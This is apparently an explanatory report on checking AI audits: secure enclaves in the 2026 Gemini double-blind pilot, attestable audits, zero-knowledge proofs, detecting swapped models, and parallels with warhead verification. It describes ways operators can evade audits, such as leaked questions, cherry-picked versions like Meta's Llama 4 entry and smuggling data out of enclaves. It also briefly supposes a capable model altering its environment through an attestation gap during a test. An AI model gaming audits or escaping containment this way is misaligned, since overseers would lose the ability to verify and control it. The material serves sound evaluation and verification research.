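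The inspector in R²esPIR reads only yes-or-no answers, so without canaries she would have little chance of noticing that someone had changed them. The simulated auditors had no canaries, and the simulation covered only tiny models, with five inputs each, and one kind of manipulation.

More access does not always help auditors. In another experiment, Goyal and colleagues trained auditors to recognise lies told by four large language models. Auditors with full access scored 0.99 on the kind of lie they had trained on, but only 0.67 on other kinds. For one kind of lie, more access made them worse.

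R²esPIR could be extended slightly to store the model's numerical score with each decision. An operator who changed a rejection into an approval would then also need a believable score. The operator could copy one from a similar applicant, as the simulated developer did, so storing scores would make cheating harder but would not replace the canaries.

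## Testing inside a secure enclave: the 2026 Gemini pilot

Unlike R²esPIR, a secure enclave can in principle keep the test questions secret from the operator, because the operator's model runs on the inspector's questions inside encrypted memory that neither side can read. On 27 August 2026, Google announced that outside evaluators had tested one of its Gemini models this way. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) reports that the evaluators could not see the model's weights and Google could not see the evaluators' prompts.

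### How leaked questions inflate a score

The pilot was mainly meant to prevent contamination. In their technical report on it, Trask and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Schaeffer and others, which found that leaked test data raised models' scores. The increase grew with the amount of data leaked and the size of the model. Larger models generally memorise more of their training data, which may explain the effect of size. If so, contamination distorts results most for the biggest models, whose owners are also the least willing to hand over the weights.

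Suppose a model gives unsafe answers to 20 per cent of harmful requests. Half of an inspector's prompts then reach its training data, and the model learns a safe answer to each of them. Its rate of unsafe answers on the same test falls to 10 per cent, but its rate on requests outside the test may still be 20 per cent. This can happen without anyone cheating, because engineers may search their logs for prompts that caused trouble and train the model to handle them as part of their job.

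### The prompts, the model and the missing scores

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, ran the first evaluation. It used prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. The prompts came from a reserve set that no model had processed. They covered chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive hazards, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. Suppliers wrote them under strict non-disclosure terms, and MLCommons did not share them widely even within the working groups that define the benchmark's hazards. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then ran a second evaluation with its own private prompts, written to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore.

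AVERI's test used Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Trask and colleagues call the model "frontier-class", which somewhat overstates its capability. When Google released the stable version in July 2025, Kilpatrick and Gleicher (2025) described it in *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite is now stable and generally available* as the fastest and cheapest model in its family. For the test, it ran in Google's cloud on a single Nvidia H100 chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, alongside an Intel processor with Intel's enclave technology, TDX. PySyft, software from the nonprofit OpenMined, handled the submission and approval of each side's code and then ran it.

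AVERI encrypted the prompts, decrypted the model's answers and had its own staff grade them. Google DeepMind saw neither prompts nor answers, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. Hiding the answers also protects the prompts, because a reader can usually guess the question from a detailed answer.

None of these three accounts gives a score, and the technical report omits the number of prompts AVERI used. The pilot is therefore evidence that two organisations can complete such a test with real secrets, but not evidence of how safe Gemini is. A score would have had limits too. MLCommons warns that a good result on its benchmark means only that the test found no critical weakness, and that results vary considerably with the choice of prompts.

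The technical report is also the participants' own account. Half of its 30 authors list Google as an affiliation, and the others come from AVERI, OpenMined, MLCommons and the Singapore institute.

### From a key in the chip to a program both sides can check

Chip makers designed enclaves for a simpler situation, in which a customer rents a computer from a cloud company she doesn't fully trust. The company could read her data, or it could run a different program from the one she asked for and send back false results. Trask and colleagues explain how an enclave addresses both problems.

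The protection starts at the factory, where the manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip. The chip derives a private key from these numbers and uses it to sign statements. The manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. If the secret numbers leak, or if the manufacturer mishandles the keys it uses to sign certificates, none of the later steps can be trusted.

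Each time an enclave starts, the chip creates a separate key, uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory, and destroys the key when the enclave stops. Software inside the enclave encrypts anything written to disk. A technician who examined the memory or the disk should find only scrambled data.

Encryption does not protect the data, however, if the program inside the enclave copies it out. The user therefore needs to know exactly what is running. As the machine starts up, each layer of software takes a fingerprint of the next before handing control to it, from the firmware through the operating system to the application. A change to any layer produces a different fingerprint. The attestation is a report containing these fingerprints, signed by the chip maker's hardware.

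A user can tell from a fingerprint whether the software has changed, but not what it does. Developers solve this with reproducible builds, in which anyone who compiles the published source code gets a bit-for-bit identical program and so the same fingerprint. The user can compile the code herself or rely on someone who has. If many people compile it, one honest person who gets a different fingerprint is enough to expose a substituted program.

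The user first verifies the manufacturer's signature on the report and compares each fingerprint in it with the one she expects. She also sends the enclave a random number and checks that it appears in the report, which stops anyone from reusing an old report. The report also contains a public key that the enclave created when it started. She uses this key to set up an encrypted connection, so she knows that the connection ends inside this enclave and not in another machine with a copy of its report. She sends her data only if everything matches.

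### When both sides have code to hide

This protects one customer from a cloud company. A double-blind evaluation has two customers who also need protection from each other.

The extension is easy if the program is public. Suppose two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing their bank balances. One of them starts an enclave running a short public program that compares two numbers, outputs which is larger, deletes both and shuts down. Both millionaires check the signed report before sending in their balances.

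PySyft applies the same idea to models and tests. One party starts and pays for the enclave, and that party's only special power is to turn it off. The owner and the evaluator each check the report and then upload their private material and code. Each can first give the other a mock version of its material, such as a fake model that accepts the same kind of input, to help them write compatible code. The enclave runs nothing until both have approved the code, and they agree beforehand who will receive the result.

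Unlike the millionaires, the two sides may not want to show each other their code. The code that runs a model can reveal its design, and an evaluator's code can reveal her scoring method. But neither side can safely approve a program it can't read, because the program might send that side's secrets out of the enclave.

Trask and colleagues get around this with an allow-list. Even a secret program consists mostly of elementary operations from public software libraries, such as adding two tables of numbers. These operations can't send anything over a network. The owner can therefore black out the sensitive parts of the code, and a tool confirms that the hidden parts call only operations on an agreed list. The evaluator sees the rest of the code and learns that the hidden parts can't send her prompts anywhere. She can hide parts of her own code in the same way.

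The allow-list doesn't cover what leaves the enclave as the official result. If the model's owner also received the result, hidden code could in principle disguise prompts as part of it. Sending the answers to the evaluator, as AVERI's test did, prevents this but leaves a risk for Google, since an evaluator's hidden code could try to disguise pieces of the model as answers. Limiting the size of the results makes this impractical. A thousand short answers come to about one megabyte, so smuggling out ten gigabytes of weights at that rate would take 10,000 tests.

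### The 2024 trial

OpenMined had rehearsed the procedure in 2024 with staff from the AI company Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute, as Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*. The rehearsal used GPT-2, a small language model that anyone can download, in place of Anthropic's private models, and five rows from a public biology dataset in place of the institute's private test.

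| | 2024 trial | 2026 pilot (AVERI's test) |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2, public | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, proprietary |
| Test | Five rows of CAMEL-bio, public | Unused AILuminate prompts |
| Model's side | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
| Evaluator's side | UK AI Safety Institute | AVERI, with MLCommons' prompts |
| Owner of the cloud | Microsoft | Google |
| Processor and graphics chip | AMD and Nvidia H100 | Intel and Nvidia H100 |
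| Who checked the attestation | Microsoft and Nvidia services | Google's services |

The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. Moving the data, running the model and returning the result took 71 seconds of that, and people spent nearly all the rest agreeing on what to run. Participants said they would have preferred a simple sign that the connection was safe, like the padlock in a web browser, to so much technical detail. Trask and colleagues found in 2026 that legal agreements and code review were still the main obstacles.

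The trial had no real secrets to protect, and the researcher could see the model's whole design. But it was a better test of the idea than the pilot in one respect, because the machine belonged to Microsoft, which owned neither the model nor the questions.

### Google's three roles

Trask and colleagues say that the cloud company and the chip maker would have to collude against the user to defeat an enclave. That is reassuring when the cloud company has no stake in the test. In the pilot, however, Google owned the model, ran the cloud, and signed and verified the attestation. AVERI needed the enclave to keep AVERI's prompts from Google, but Google supplied much of the evidence that it did.

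Trask and colleagues concede that this arrangement requires more trust in Google. Google could not have forged a signature from Intel's or Nvidia's chips by itself, since both were separate companies. But an evaluator who relies on Google's checking service doesn't examine that signature herself, so Google could have given her a false verdict without help from either company.

AVERI could not inspect all the code. Gemini's software includes Google's own versions of some operations, and replacing them with open-source ones would have taken too much engineering work. AVERI therefore knowingly accepted an allow-list that didn't cover everything. Some uninspected Google code may have handled the prompts in readable form inside the enclave, and AVERI had to rely on the surrounding software to stop that code from sending anything out, or else on Google's good faith.

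Evaluators also can't fully verify the surrounding software. Google publishes the source code and expected fingerprints of the operating system that runs inside its enclaves, and outsiders have validated the build process. But they can't reproduce the individual builds, because each one requires Google's private signing keys. An evaluator who confirms that the fingerprint matches the one Google published therefore still has to trust Google that it belongs to the published code.

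The security company CENSUS had examined the same combination of Intel and Nvidia chips in Google's cloud in April 2025. CENSUS's *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025) found that the enclave's protections generally worked as intended. CENSUS rebuilt one of Intel's components from source and got the expected fingerprint. It could not do this for Intel's TDX module, which isolates the enclave from the rest of the machine, because Intel offered no way to reproduce it. Google also did not publish the source of the first firmware that loads inside the enclave.

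CENSUS also found that Intel holds keys with which it could sign a falsified report that would pass every signature check. CENSUS considered this unlikely, but anyone relying on the signature has to trust Intel not to do it. Nvidia's own report covers the graphics chip's firmware but not the driver, the program through which the rest of the machine controls the chip, so the evaluator has to check the driver through the processor's report.

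Trask and colleagues partly answer worries about the closed layers. The lowest layers come from the processor's maker and are identical for every user of the chip. An operator can't alter them for one evaluator, and a hidden flaw in them would endanger all the chip maker's customers. This is a good reason to think nobody would build a trap there just to read AVERI's prompts, but it does not apply to Google's model code, which was specific to the test.

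Mistakes are a more ordinary danger than collusion, and an enclave can leak because of the software around its chips even when the chips work perfectly. Meta uses enclaves to process WhatsApp messages with AI, and an outside review of that system by Trail of Bits found 28 issues, eight of them serious enough that attackers could have bypassed its privacy guarantees. The firm's *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) explains that the system loaded some settings after it had taken the fingerprint, so an insider could have changed how the software behaved without changing the fingerprint. It also describes the fixes.

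### Who can touch the machine

Researchers with physical access to a machine have broken the guarantees of enclaves from the leading chip makers. Intel and AMD say their enclaves are not designed to withstand such attacks. The user therefore depends on whoever guards the building, which in the pilot was Google.

In *Move fast, make shit*, the blogger deeglaze accepts this but still defends the technology. Deeglaze argues that users always have to trust the host, since no system is unbreakable, and that a cloud company has no commercial reason to attack its own customers. On this view, enclaves are useful mainly because they prevent an honest host from being forced to hand over data.

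The argument is weaker when the host is also the company under test, because Google had at least some interest in the prompts. But stealing them would have put at risk its business of selling enclaves to customers who rely on their secrecy, and would only have improved its cheapest model's score on a benchmark whose hazard categories are already public. A company would have more to gain from stealing the prompts in a compulsory test that could lead to a large fine or keep a major model off the market.

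These weaknesses matter much less if the operator is merely careless. If the enclave works as described, the prompts never enter Google's ordinary logs, so nobody can add them to a training set by accident, which a no-logging promise can't guarantee.

An evaluator who wants more protection could use a cloud that belongs to neither side, as the 2024 trial did, though a company such as Google may not want its weights on a competitor's machines. She could also check the processor's report against Intel's published certificates herself, without relying on a checking service, as CENSUS did successfully on Google's machines. Or she could run the test on hardware that both sides have sealed for the purpose.

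None of this would prove that the model in the enclave is the one that serves the public.

### Where "less than 5 per cent" comes from

Trask and colleagues write that the enclave adds less than 5 per cent to the computing needed. The account of the 2024 trial gives the same figure. Neither team reports measuring it. The 2026 report cites for it a 2023 article on the technical blog of Nvidia, which makes and sells the chip.

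The figure is plausible for this kind of test. Much of the extra work comes from encrypting data moving between the processor and the graphics chip. A language model's weights are sent once and then stay in the graphics chip's memory, and prompts and answers are much smaller. A task that constantly moved large amounts of data between the two chips would probably slow down more.

Some outside support comes from *TRUCE*, a 2024 paper on a system for keeping test questions private, which found the overhead of enclaves "negligible". Microsoft, which produced it, also rents out enclaves, so it isn't an entirely disinterested source either.

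The exact overhead hardly affects the choice, however. For a ten-hour test, an overhead of 5 per cent adds half an hour and one of 20 per cent adds two hours, while lawyers and engineers may need weeks to agree on the terms.

### Answering questions without decrypting them

If the model can answer encrypted questions without decrypting them, nobody has to trust a chip maker. *TRUCE* includes this option alongside enclaves.

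One method is to split each secret number into two random-looking shares and give one to each of two separate computers. Suppose the evaluator's number is 7 and she splits it into 12 and −5. Neither computer can work out the 7 from its own share. To multiply the number by 3, each computer multiplies its share by 3. The results are 36 and −15, which add up to 21, the right answer.

But a neural network also has steps that don't work this way. A common one replaces every negative number with zero and leaves positive numbers alone. Applied to 7, it should give 7, but if each computer applies it to its own share, they get 12 and 0, which add up to 12. The computers have to exchange many messages to get the right answer without revealing the 7. The weights are secret too, and multiplying two secret numbers also takes extra messages. A language model repeats such steps an enormous number of times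 for every word it writes.

Encryption that allows arithmetic on encrypted numbers, which R²esPIR uses for its private reads, has a similar limitation. It handles addition and multiplication, but other operations need approximations that take a lot of computation.

*TRUCE* calls the computational overhead of enclaves "negligible" but that of the cryptographic route only "tractable". For models of around seven billion parameters, which are small by current standards, published cryptographic prototypes have typically taken between tens of seconds and several minutes to produce one token (a word or part of a word). At one minute per token, one installation would need about 139 days to produce 1,000 answers of 200 tokens each. In an enclave, a model that produces 100 tokens a second would finish in about 35 minutes, including the 5 per cent overhead.

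Encrypted computing hides the questions from the operator, but doesn't by itself prove that the operator ran the right model or ran it faithfully. An enclave's signed report at least provides evidence of what software was running. The extra time encrypted computing takes might be acceptable for a short test with yes-or-no answers, but not for the long answers and multi-step tasks in most current evaluations.

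### Larger models and closer inspection

The pilot's model fitted on one chip. Trask and colleagues say leading models are growing beyond trillions of parameters. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes, so it needs at least 13 chips like the H100, not counting working memory. Those chips would all have to belong to the same protected system, with encrypted links between them.

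In 2025, secure enclaves on the H100 could not yet use several graphics chips at once. *Attestable Audits* (2025) noted this limit in its own enclaves, and CENSUS found that encrypted transfers between the chips were not yet switched on. Trask and colleagues say their next step is clusters of many machines. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that larger clusters bring a new risk, because the timing of messages between chips could reveal how a proprietary model is built.

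Enclaves could also let evaluators do more than question a model. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) argues that outside evaluators need to examine a model's internals, for instance to find a hidden trigger that makes it misbehave. The paper describes a level of access that lets an evaluator run any analysis on a model without copying its weights. Tinfoil (2026), a company that sells enclave-based computing, describes an arrangement that could provide this access. The auditor brings her own data and code, runs them against the weights inside the enclave, and leaves with only the results that both sides agreed to release.

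The agreed results would need tighter limits than in the Gemini pilot. A model's answers reveal little about its weights, but measurements of its internal activity can reveal much more, so the owner would want to know exactly which measurements were leaving the enclave.

Trask and colleagues also speculate that an enclave could help contain a highly capable model during a test. They suggest that if the model tried to alter its own weights or the software around it, the fingerprint would no longer match and the machine would halt at once. But they also warn that an administrator who can log in to a badly configured enclave could change the code after the signed report has gone out. A model that altered its surroundings during a test would exploit the same gap, and only a system that kept checking the software while it ran would notice.

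## Is the tested model the one in use? Llama 4 and attestable audits

An enclave can keep a test secret without ensuring that customers get the model that was tested. In April 2025 Meta released the language model Llama 4 Maverick for anyone to download. It also promoted the model's high rank on LMArena, a public leaderboard, but the version it had entered there was different from the one it released.

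LMArena shows each visitor two anonymous answers to a question she has typed and asks which she prefers. It turns the votes into scores, on a scale where a model with a 100-point lead over another wins about 64 per cent of the contests between them. Meta's entry, Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, came second to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that LMArena then tested the released version, which came 32nd.

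The experimental version wrote longer answers, with more formatting and many emojis. It came fifth in a ranking that LMArena adjusts for such features. The fall to 32nd probably sounds worse than it was, because The Decoder found that the differences between scores were often small.

LMArena published more than 2,000 of the contests and said Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised the model to please voters. Meta replied that it experiments with many versions and that this one was optimised for chat. Its head of generative AI also denied that the company had trained Llama 4 on test sets. As heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out, LMArena had not explicitly forbidden customised versions, and Meta's label included the word "experimental". But readers were not told that the score came from a different version than the one they could download.

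This was milder than secretly swapping models during an inspection. People also discovered it within days, because anyone could run the released version and compare the answers. Customers of a company that keeps its weights private can't do that.

### The best of 27 versions

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) tracked the anonymous models on LMArena between January and March 2025. They attributed 27 of them to Meta before Llama 4's release, or 43 counting those on a separate leaderboard for models that process images. They couldn't see the private scores, so they don't know how much Meta gained by choosing among the models.

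To measure the effect, they entered two identical copies of a model made by Cohere, the AI company where several of them work. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four models in between. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the difference between the identical copies was only noise, because their margins of error overlapped. That is true, but a company that can publish its luckiest score benefits from noise. The margins were about 20 points either way, wide enough that the luckiest of 27 identical copies would on average score about 20 points above its true level. LMArena calculated a smaller gain, about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said it disappears as new votes come in. The two figures are compatible because more votes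 narrow the margins.

New votes don't remove the advantage if voters really prefer the chosen version. LMArena thinks a good benchmark should work this way, because it helps companies find their best models. The argument is reasonable if the company then releases the version it chose, but Meta did not do this with Maverick.

LMArena (2025) now lists only models that the public can use, and marks a score as preliminary until enough people have voted since the model's release. Companies may still test several private versions. LMArena shares conversations with the companies whose unreleased models it tests, so each extra version gives a company more of the prompts. When Singh and colleagues tested three versions instead of one, the share of prompts they collected rose from 5.9 to 19.4 per cent.

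### Choosing a model that passes

Proof that the tested model is the one in use would not show why the operator chose it. In *Adversarial Multiplicity*, Chou, Huynh and colleagues (2026) studied a developer who trains many models of nearly equal accuracy and keeps the one whose decisions best suit the developer. They trained at least 2,398 models on each of four datasets and kept those whose error was within 1 per cent of a reference model's.

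For 38 per cent of the defendants in the COMPAS data on reoffending and 13 per cent of the applicants in a set of home-loan data, at least one of these models reversed the reference model's decision. Further checks on accuracy and fairness reduced the shares to 23 and 9 per cent. Reversing all those decisions may take a different model for each person, but an operator facing a single lawsuit needs to reverse only one decision.

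Chou and colleagues compared this with editing a model's parameters by hand after training. The table gives their conclusions on what an auditor would notice, assuming the developer tells no outright lies.

| What the auditor gets | Edited model | Model chosen from many |
|---|---|---|
| Documents and the model's outputs | Escapes | Escapes |
| Also the chance to question the model | Escapes | Escapes |
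| Also the training data and code | Caught | Escapes |
| Also a plan of the search, filed in advance | Caught | Caught |

The chosen model passes the third audit because it does come from the code and data that the developer discloses. Only the advance plan would show the auditor that the developer had departed from its planned search. Chou and colleagues reviewed 54 laws, guidance documents and standards and found no field that requires such a plan.

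### Attestable audits

*Attestable Audits* addresses the narrower problem of substitution. Its design extends the secure enclave from the test to the public service, in three steps.

The first is optional. If the model is too big for the enclave that will run the test, another enclave makes a compressed copy and signs a statement linking the copy's fingerprint to the original's.

The second step is a double-blind test like the Gemini pilot. The enclave releases one overall result and signs a statement that ties that result to the fingerprints of the model, the auditor's questions and her scoring code. The statement goes into a public log.

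The third step covers ordinary use. The public service also runs in an enclave, which fetches the audit statements from the log and does not start if the operator loads a model with a different fingerprint. A customer's software checks the chip maker's signature before sending her question. Each answer comes with a new signed statement linking the model, the question, the answer and the audit result. If the answer later proves harmful, she can show the statement to a regulator. Similarly, the operator of a self-driving car could prove in court which model was driving at the time of an accident and that it had been audited.

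The protection covers only customers whose software makes these checks. An operator could send everyone else to a cheaper model, so an inspector should also test the service from an account that doesn't ask for a signed statement.

The prototype tested an eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, compressed to four bits per parameter, on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. It ran in Amazon's enclaves, which had no graphics chips, and produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 for an uncompressed model on a graphics chip outside an enclave.

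*Attestable Audits* puts the cost of using the enclave at 2.2 times that of an ordinary processor and 21.7 times that of a graphics chip. The second figure seems to be a mistake. The paper lists prices of $5.80 per 100,000 tokens in the enclave and $0.12 on the graphics chip, so the enclave costs 48 times as much. The figure of 21.7 matches the price on the ordinary processor outside the enclave, $2.61, divided by the price on the graphics chip.

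Either way, most of the extra cost came from running without a graphics chip. According to the paper, the factor could be as low as five with one, while the teams behind the 2024 enclave trial and the Gemini pilot claimed an overhead below 5 per cent. But here the operator pays the extra cost on every customer's request, rather than only on the test as in a normal audit.

Another gap is that the design lets an operator serve the full model when only a compressed copy has been audited. The signed statement proves that the copy was made from the full model, but not that the two behave alike. In the prototype, the compressed model answered 51.4 per cent of general-knowledge questions correctly and the full model 58.9 per cent, though other settings also differed. A deceptive operator might try to train a model whose faults disappear under compression.

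Users must also trust the maker of the enclave, which was Amazon in the prototype. Running the audit on several makers' chips would let each user rely on the maker she trusts most, but it would also make a leak more likely, because an attacker who broke any one of the enclaves could read the model and the questions.

### Zero-knowledge proofs hide the model, not the test

An operator can also prove its model's score without an enclave. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* introduced ZkAudit, a system for doing this, in 2024. The operator publishes fingerprints of its training data and weights and, without revealing the data or weights themselves, proves that it trained the model on that data. The inspector then sends an audit function, a calculation to perform on the data and weights. For example, the function could run the model on the 400 loan questions and compute the gap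 between the two groups' approval rates. The operator returns the result with a proof that it is correct.

This hides the model from the inspector, but the operator can still read every test question because the calculation has to run on the operator's computers. The proof also reveals the model's architecture, and it can't show whether someone planted misleading examples in the training data.

Such proofs used to be far too slow for large models. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured an earlier system, zkLLM, at 388 seconds for one run of a model with seven billion parameters. Bicakci, in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (April 2026), still judged the technique prohibitively compute-intensive for models with tens of billions of parameters.

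That judgement may already be out of date. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports that proving 512 tokens takes 16 seconds for a model with 125 million parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. *Sable* (November 2026) reports 0.48 to 0.75 trillionths of a second per parameter and token for a model with 32 billion parameters. At that rate, proving 1,000 answers of 200 tokens each would take 50 to 80 minutes, whereas the encrypted computing described earlier would need months for a much smaller model.

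Sable's proofs show that the calculation is correct but do not yet hide the weights. According to *Sable*, the FlashProve system hides them and runs at a similar speed on a larger model, although that model uses only some of its parameters for each token. Speeds depend heavily on the equipment. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports that proving 16 tokens from the smallest version of GPT-2 took 104 seconds on an ordinary processor.

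A faster method checks only a sample of the calculation. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, the operator commits to every intermediate number, which takes about six milliseconds, and reveals a few of them for checking. The sample includes some of the model's weights, so this method keeps less of the model secret. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) recommends full zero-knowledge proofs for occasional audits, and sampling or enclaves for services that handle constant requests.

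A proof about the test doesn't show which model customers get. An inspector could buy some answers as an ordinary customer and later demand proof that the committed model produced them. The operator wouldn't know which customer was the inspector, so it would have to be ready to prove this for any answer. It would need to keep each request and the random numbers used to select the words in the answer.

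### Commit first, test afterwards

If the inspector has to show the operator her questions, she can at least wait until it is too late to change the model. Suppose a regulator wants to test the loan model in March:

| Date | What happens | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | The operator publishes a fingerprint of its weights, settings and filters | Changing the model to suit the test |
| 2 March | The regulator publishes a fingerprint of her 400 questions | Changing the questions to get a particular result |
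| 3 March | She sends the questions | |
| 5 March | The operator returns the answers, with a proof that the committed model gave them | Editing the answers or using another model |
| 10 March | She publishes the score and the questions | Disputes about what she asked |

Without the proof on 5 March, the operator could still falsify answers. Instead of the proof, the regulator could accept a signed statement from an enclave or ask a mutually trusted third party to rerun the committed model. The timeline also works only if the questions stay secret until 3 March, because an operator who sees them in February can train the model on them before committing to it.

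From 3 March, the regulator can't reuse the test, because the operator knows the questions and its next model may have learned the answers. If she has 2,000 questions and uses 400 each time, she can run five tests. She should divide the questions into batches at random before the first test, because otherwise a change in the score might only reflect a harder batch.

Loan applicants are easy to invent, so a regulator can write a program that produces as many as she needs. She could publish the program and hold a public lottery, after the operator commits to a model, to determine which applicants it produces. An operator who trained its model to treat all of them fairly would be doing what the rule requires, provided the invented applicants resemble real ones. But questions about biological weapons need expert authors, and writing new questions after every test would be expensive.

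Commitments alone don't stop an operator from choosing a favourable model. The operator could commit to 27 versions on 1 March, test them all, and announce the best. The regulator can prevent this by accepting only one commitment or by publishing the score of every version. Singh and colleagues recommend that LMArena publish every version's score and limit how many private versions a company can test at once.

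### Detecting a switch from the answers

An inspector can look for model substitution without the operator's help by examining the text the operator's system returns. *API-TAIL* describes a test for models whose weights are public. The inspector sends 200 ordinary prompts, then runs the claimed model on her own computer to calculate how improbable each answer is under that model. Honest providers use different settings, which tend to make all the answers somewhat more or less probable, so the test first corrects for any shift across the whole batch. It then counts the answers that are still more than three standard deviations more improbable than expected. For one model answering at normal length, six or more such answers triggered an alarm.

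The test costs less than 16 US cents in fees and takes a few minutes on a graphics chip. On 26 services that the test's developers classed as honest, its false alarm rate was at most 6.9 per cent, and usually far lower. The table shows how likely the test is to catch a provider that claims to serve the model Qwen3.8-27B but answers a tenth of requests with something else.

| Substitute | 200 prompts | 400 prompts |
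|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, another company's model | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller relative | 99% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, from an outside provider | 69% | 93% |
| Qwen3.6-27B from its developer's own service | 0% | 0% |

The last two rows are for the same model on two services, so how a provider runs a model can matter as much as which model it runs. One service that openly adds its own instructions to every request set off the alarm in 79 per cent of tests with short answers and 99 per cent of those with normal answers.

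A flag is therefore a reason to investigate further, not proof of fraud. Suppose five of 100 providers cheat, and a test catches 69 per cent of cheats and wrongly flags 5 per cent of honest providers. It will flag three or four cheats and about five honest providers. Repeating the test will clear honest providers that were flagged by chance, but not those flagged because of unusual settings.

Other tests have done worse. In *API-TAIL*'s comparison, an adapted version of the rank-based uniformity test never caught a one-in-ten substitution with 200 short answers. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* reports that programs trained to recognise a model's writing style did no better than guessing, at about 50 per cent, when distinguishing compressed models from the originals.

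If the weights are private, the inspector can't calculate how surprising an answer is. She can only compare two sets of answers, such as one from the public service and one from the version she tested. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* tried this kind of comparison on smaller models and caught compressed versions less than 20 per cent of the time, even when the provider used them for every request.

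### When the model changes every week

A fingerprint changes if the operator alters a single number in the weights, so an audit of one week's model doesn't formally cover the next week's. Testing every weekly update with 400 fresh questions would take 20,800 questions a year. Statistical checks are unlikely to show which updates matter, because *API-TAIL* had the most trouble with the previous release of the same model, and a week's changes will usually be smaller than those between releases.

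Chou and colleagues accept that a plan filed in advance doesn't suit a product that changes constantly, since even its goals may change. They recommend that companies keep dated versions of the model, so that a court or regulator can judge a disputed decision using the version that made it.

Combined with weekly commitments, an archive would also let a regulator test old versions with new questions. The operator could no longer adapt those versions to her test. Storage would be a minor expense, because a model with a trillion parameters at one byte each takes up one terabyte. To discourage the operator from deliberately losing versions that might fail, she could treat a missing version as a failed one.

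She wouldn't need to test every version. If she picks 12 of the year's 52 versions at random, she has a 77 per cent chance of missing a fault that lasted one week, but only a 10 per cent chance of missing one that lasted eight weeks. However, people harmed by a faulty version in March might not learn of it until the following January, so she would still want to test major updates before release.

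## Inspecting on the host's premises: nuclear warheads and sealed AI hardware

Nuclear inspectors also have to guard against substitution. A country that has agreed to dismantle 100 warheads could present fakes and keep the real ones, or remove some plutonium from each warhead before handing it over. The inspector can't open a warhead because its design is secret and could help other countries build their own. She also has to work on the premises of the operator, which arms-control specialists call the host, and each side distrusts any instrument the other has handled.

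The United States and Russia largely avoided this problem by limiting deployed weapons, which sit on missiles, submarines and bombers that are easy to count. In *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, Glaser, Barak and Goldston (2012) point out that future treaties may also cover warheads in storage, which inspectors would have to check individually.

*Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes how the United States and Russia handled inspection instruments under the New START treaty, which ran until February 2026. Inspectors who brought their own neutron detectors had to send them to the host country 30 days ahead. The host could spend eight hours examining and partly dismantling them with an inspector present, and it stored them between uses. The host needed this access to check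 that the detectors wouldn't record its secrets, but the access also gave it a chance to tamper with them. The risk was tolerable because the detectors were simple counters, used mainly to confirm that certain objects contained no nuclear material.

### Information barriers

An information barrier is a sealed computer attached to a measuring instrument. It analyses the secret measurement and shows only the conclusion, for example with a green or red light.

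The simplest barriers check agreed properties, such as whether an object contains at least a certain mass of plutonium. Russia, the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on this approach from 1996 to 2002. But a host who knows the threshold also knows how much plutonium it can remove. If the threshold is two kilograms and a warhead contains three, the host can remove one kilogram and still pass. A barrier can instead compare the object with a reference warhead, which prevents this but requires the computer to handle far more detailed secrets.

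The inspector has little reason to trust a green light, because it looks the same whether the computer has measured a real warhead or someone has wired the light to turn green. She could try the instrument on an object that should fail, but its software might detect the test, as Volkswagen's did with emissions tests. The host worries that hidden memory in the instrument will let the inspector take secrets home. A stricter information barrier reassures the host but leaves the inspector with even less to check.

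### A measurement that cancels out

Glaser, Barak and Goldston proposed a way to do without the computer in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014). The two sides would never record the secret measurement, so they would not need to hide it.

The host places the warhead between a neutron source and a row of detectors. Dense parts of the warhead block more neutrons, so the detector counts form a picture, like an X-ray. The detectors contain tiny droplets that turn into visible bubbles when neutrons hit them. The bubbles stay, so each detector keeps a running total without electronics.

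Before the inspection, the host exposes the detectors to neutrons in private, so that each one starts with some bubbles already in it. The two sides have agreed on a number, N_max, which is the count a detector would reach with nothing in front of it. The host chooses each starting count, or preload, as

preload = N_max − expected count behind a genuine warhead

For example, suppose N_max is 1,200 and a fake lacks some of the dense material:

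| Position of detector | Preload | Added behind genuine warhead | Total | Added behind fake | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behind a dense part | 900 | 300 | 1,200 | 700 | 1,600 |
| Behind a thin part | 400 | 800 | 1,200 | 800 | 1,200 |
| Beside the warhead | 0 | 1,200 | 1,200 | 1,200 | 1,200 |

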